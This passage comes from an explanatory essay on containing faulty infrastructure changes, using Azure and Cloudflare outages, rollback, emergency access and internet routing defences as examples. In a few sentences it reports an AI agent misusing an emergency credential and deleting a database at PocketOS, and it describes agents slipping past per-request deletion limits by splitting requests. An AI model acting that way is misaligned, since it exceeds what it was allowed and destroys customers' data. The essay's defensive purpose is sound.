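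The rollout had stages within each gateway, but it relied on a flawed health check to move from one stage to the next. The pause had undone the staging across gateways. Microsoft planned a change by the end of October 2026 to make paused updates resume gradually, and planned to improve the ExpressRoute health checks by March 2027.

An agent could easily cause a similar surge. If a company pauses its agents for a holiday and 300 approved changes accumulate, an agent told to "resume normal work" may apply them all in the first hour. Each change would be correct and individually approved. A limit on the total number of changes per hour would spread them out even if nobody had thought to specify a pace.

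### Stopping unusually large changes

At Azure, monitoring detected lost connections at 20:43, but engineers did not pause updates until 21:45. An automatic stop can act much sooner. It counts something simple, such as deleted records or withdrawn addresses, and halts the work when the count exceeds a set limit.

In February 2026, a clean-up task at Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' IP addresses in 50 minutes, an average of 22 blocks a minute. Cloudflare then planned monitoring that, as Tuber and Trumic describe it, would detect changes that happen too fast or too broadly and block further deployment. At the task's average pace, a limit of, for example, 50 withdrawals in ten minutes would have halted it in less than three minutes, after about 50 blocks had been withdrawn.

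Such a limit would not have required anyone to detect the fault in the query, because removing thousands of customers in an afternoon is almost never right. When it is right, for example because a company is closing a service, someone can lift the limit for that one job.

The right level is hard to set. A low limit interrupts ordinary work, and people get used to raising it, but raising it too far lets through serious errors that happen to be small in scale. An agent may also get around a limit on each request without meaning to, for example by making 20 requests when told that it can delete at most 50 records at a time. The limit therefore has to count all requests over a period, including those from other agents, and the agent's account should not be able to change it.

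An automatic response can also make an outage worse. On 29 September 2026, the day before the gateway incident, a routine software release in Azure's Sweden Central region cleared several caches, which are temporary stores of frequently used data. Requests to a service behind Microsoft's AI products rose to about 20 times their normal level. A health check tested whether each running copy of the service could connect to a database. Overloaded copies could not, so the system restarted them. This left fewer copies to handle the requests, so more of them failed the check.

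The database was healthy throughout. Engineers added capacity, which did not help, and finally changed the health check to stop depending on the connection. The restarts stopped, and the service recovered 18 minutes later. Automatic restarts were a sound way to fix broken copies but did harm when a copy was only busy.

### Returning to the last known good configuration

A last known good configuration is a saved copy of the settings from a time when the system worked. Going back to it shortens *t*, because engineers can restore service first and find the cause later.

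On 30 September, the ExpressRoute gateways tried unsuccessfully for about 30 minutes to fetch their configurations, then loaded the copies stored on their own machines and reconnected. Microsoft records this at 22:36 UTC, over an hour before its engineers identified the change that had slowed the shared service. The copies were useful because they were local, whereas Azure's automatic rollback in July had needed the connection that the outage had cut.

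Cloudflare adopted the same principle under the name "fail stale". If a new file for its bot detection is unreadable, the software should now reject it and keep using the old one. If there is no old one, the software can either fail open, which lets traffic through without the check, or fail closed, which blocks the traffic. Cloudflare's teams reviewed this choice for each important product, and bot detection fails open.

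Neither failing open nor failing closed suits every system. Suppose the office router can't read its new filter for the payroll server and has no earlier copy. If it fails open, guests can reach payroll. If it fails closed, nobody can, possibly on payday. Someone has to decide in advance which is worse, and that decision is part of a specification.

Rollback can cause problems even when it works. If the last change closed a security hole, undoing it reopens the hole. A saved copy may also refer to machines that have since moved, so that it no longer describes the system correctly. Rollback also requires a reliable way to identify which copy is good. Azure Front Door lost its saved copy in October 2025 because bad data had passed the health checks and replaced it.

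Cloudflare had a related problem with its address database in February, because the same records held both customers' settings and the network's current state. Tuber and Trumic plan to take snapshots of the database and apply them to the network in stages. Engineers could then return the network to an earlier snapshot while they repaired the database. Customers would be unable to make changes during that time, but their services would stay online.

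### Access during an outage

Engineers can use a saved configuration only if they can reach the machines. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so an outage of those products could lock out the engineers who had to fix them. Before Code Orange, only a handful of employees could use the emergency routes, and those routes gave access to few tools.

The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services. On 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using them. The drill matters because people rarely use emergency access, and a password or script may have stopped working since anyone last tried it.

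Recovery access should not depend on the network, login system, address records or phones that an outage might disable. Neither should any agent that helps with repairs. An agent that runs in the failed cloud, or reaches its model over the failed network, will be unavailable when engineers need it.

Emergency access is itself a risk because it usually bypasses normal controls. Each backup credential for people is another that an agent could find and misuse, as an agent did with a credential at PocketOS. A company should therefore keep these credentials where its agents cannot read them and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses one.

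### Which defences stop a route leak

A company that rolls out changes to its own machines in stages is still exposed to other networks' mistakes, so networks also need defences at the borders between them. Four such defences are in use or under development, and each stops different errors.

A prefix limit caps the number of address blocks for which a router will accept routes from a neighbour. If a customer normally announces ten routes, its provider might set the limit at 20. A leak of thousands of routes then exceeds the limit, and the router usually closes the connection, which also cuts off the customer's legitimate routes. A leak of five routes gets through because the total stays below the limit.

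Origin validation checks whether the network at the start of a path may announce the address block. The holder of the block signs a record that names the permitted network and the smallest piece it may announce, and other networks reject routes that conflict with the record. This works well against a mistyped block that belongs to someone else, the most disruptive error in the 2002 routing study. But most leaked routes pass the check because their origin is correct.

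The internet standard RFC 9234, from 2022, deals with leaks directly. Two neighbouring routers state their relationship when they connect, for example provider and customer. If their statements don't fit together, the connection fails, so a wrong role usually becomes obvious at once. The routers then handle routes in three steps:

1. When a route passes from a provider to a customer, or between peers, a router attaches a mark called "Only to Customer".
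2. A router does not send a marked route to a provider or a peer.
3. If a marked route nevertheless arrives from a customer, the receiving router treats it as a leak and does not use it.

The fourth defence, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), checks the path a route has taken. Each network signs a list of its providers. A route that arrives from a customer should have travelled only from customers up to their providers. In the 2019 leak, Verizon's customer Allegheny sent it routes that had passed from Level 3 to the small provider DQE. If Level 3 had published a list of its providers that omitted DQE, Verizon could have rejected those routes, even if DQE and Allegheny did not use ASPA.

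Three earlier errors show how the defences differ:

| Defence | Leak through Allegheny, 2019 | Cloudflare's leak from Miami, January 2026 | Mistyped block belonging to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix limit | Yes, with a limit near Allegheny's usual number | Only if the leak exceeded a neighbour's limit | No |
| Origin validation | Yes for Cloudflare's split blocks, because its record prohibited them | No, because the origins were correct | Yes, if the holder has signed a record |
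| RFC 9234 | Yes, if Allegheny used it, or if DQE and Verizon both did | Yes, if Cloudflare used it | No |
| ASPA | Yes, if Level 3 had a record and Verizon checked it | Yes for Meta's routes to Lumen, if Meta had a record and Lumen checked it | No |

The four defences reject route announcements that shouldn't exist. They cannot restore withdrawn routes, so none of them would have helped in February or July 2026, when Cloudflare and Azure withdrew valid ones.

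Adoption is uneven. Origin validation is well established, and signed records have covered more than half of the routes in the internet's main table since 2024, but a record protects an address block only where other networks check it. RFC 9234 and ASPA are at an earlier stage. Cloudflare had campaigned for safer routing for years, but at the time of its January 2026 leak it had not yet introduced RFC 9234, which would have stopped the leak. In their review of the incident, Herdes and Strickx wrote that the company was still testing router manufacturers' versions of RFC 9234, and they treated wider adoption of ASPA as a long-term aim.

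RFC 9234 is particularly useful against faults in automation because it doesn't rely on the routing policy. With the standard in use, Cloudflare's Miami router would not have passed other companies' routes to a provider or a peer, even after the automation had damaged the router's rules. The standard would also block those routes if an agent misread its instructions and wrote an equally bad rule.

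This works because the relationship between two networks rarely changes, while the purpose changes from edit to edit. An operator states the relationship once, and it applies to every later change. Some pairs of networks need separate connections or exceptions because their relationship is more complicated, such as when one is the other's customer for some address blocks and its peer for others.

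### Harm that the limits miss

Limits on spread and duration rely on someone being able to reverse the change, but a deletion may be final. A staged deletion that stops at 5% of customers has still destroyed those customers' data, and *t* has no limit for them. The PocketOS deletion had no stages because one command deleted one company's database. A delay, like the one Railway added afterwards, is more useful here because the customer can still undo the deletion. Backups serve the same purpose if the account that deletes the data can't delete them too.

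A rollout tests a change only under the conditions that occur during the rollout, so it can miss harm that appears later. UniSuper's private cloud worked for a year before Google's systems deleted it on a date that nobody had meant to set. According to Deutscher, the Windows defect behind the Exchange Online outage had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Those conditions can be rare. Suppose that maintenance reduces capacity 5% of the time, Teams traffic moves to the email gateways 2% of the time, and demand is at its peak 20% of the time. If the three are independent, they coincide 0.02% of the time, or less than two hours a year. Even a month-long rollout would probably miss them. A load test that combines them would be more likely to find the defect, but someone would have to think of the combination.

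The remaining weakness is in the health checks used during a staged rollout. A misplaced payroll rule would pass them at each stage and reach every office, because guests who open the payroll page cause no errors or complaints. To detect the fault, the company would need a specific test, such as a machine on the guest network that regularly tries to open the payroll page and should fail.

This matters more for agents than for people, because the system does not immediately report most of the errors that remain in the strongest agents' work. Staged rollout may therefore catch a smaller share of an agent's faults than of a technician's, unless the company also improves its measures. In the formula, *s* would then be close to 100% for the faults that remain.

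Better measures of health still leave the problem of incomplete goals, because someone has to decide what counts as healthy. Microsoft's update system checked that a gateway was running, but customers needed one that could route their traffic. Cloudflare plans to monitor whether its customers' own services work and to use the results to stop dangerous changes. That is closer to what customers want, but it will still miss connections that work when they should be blocked.
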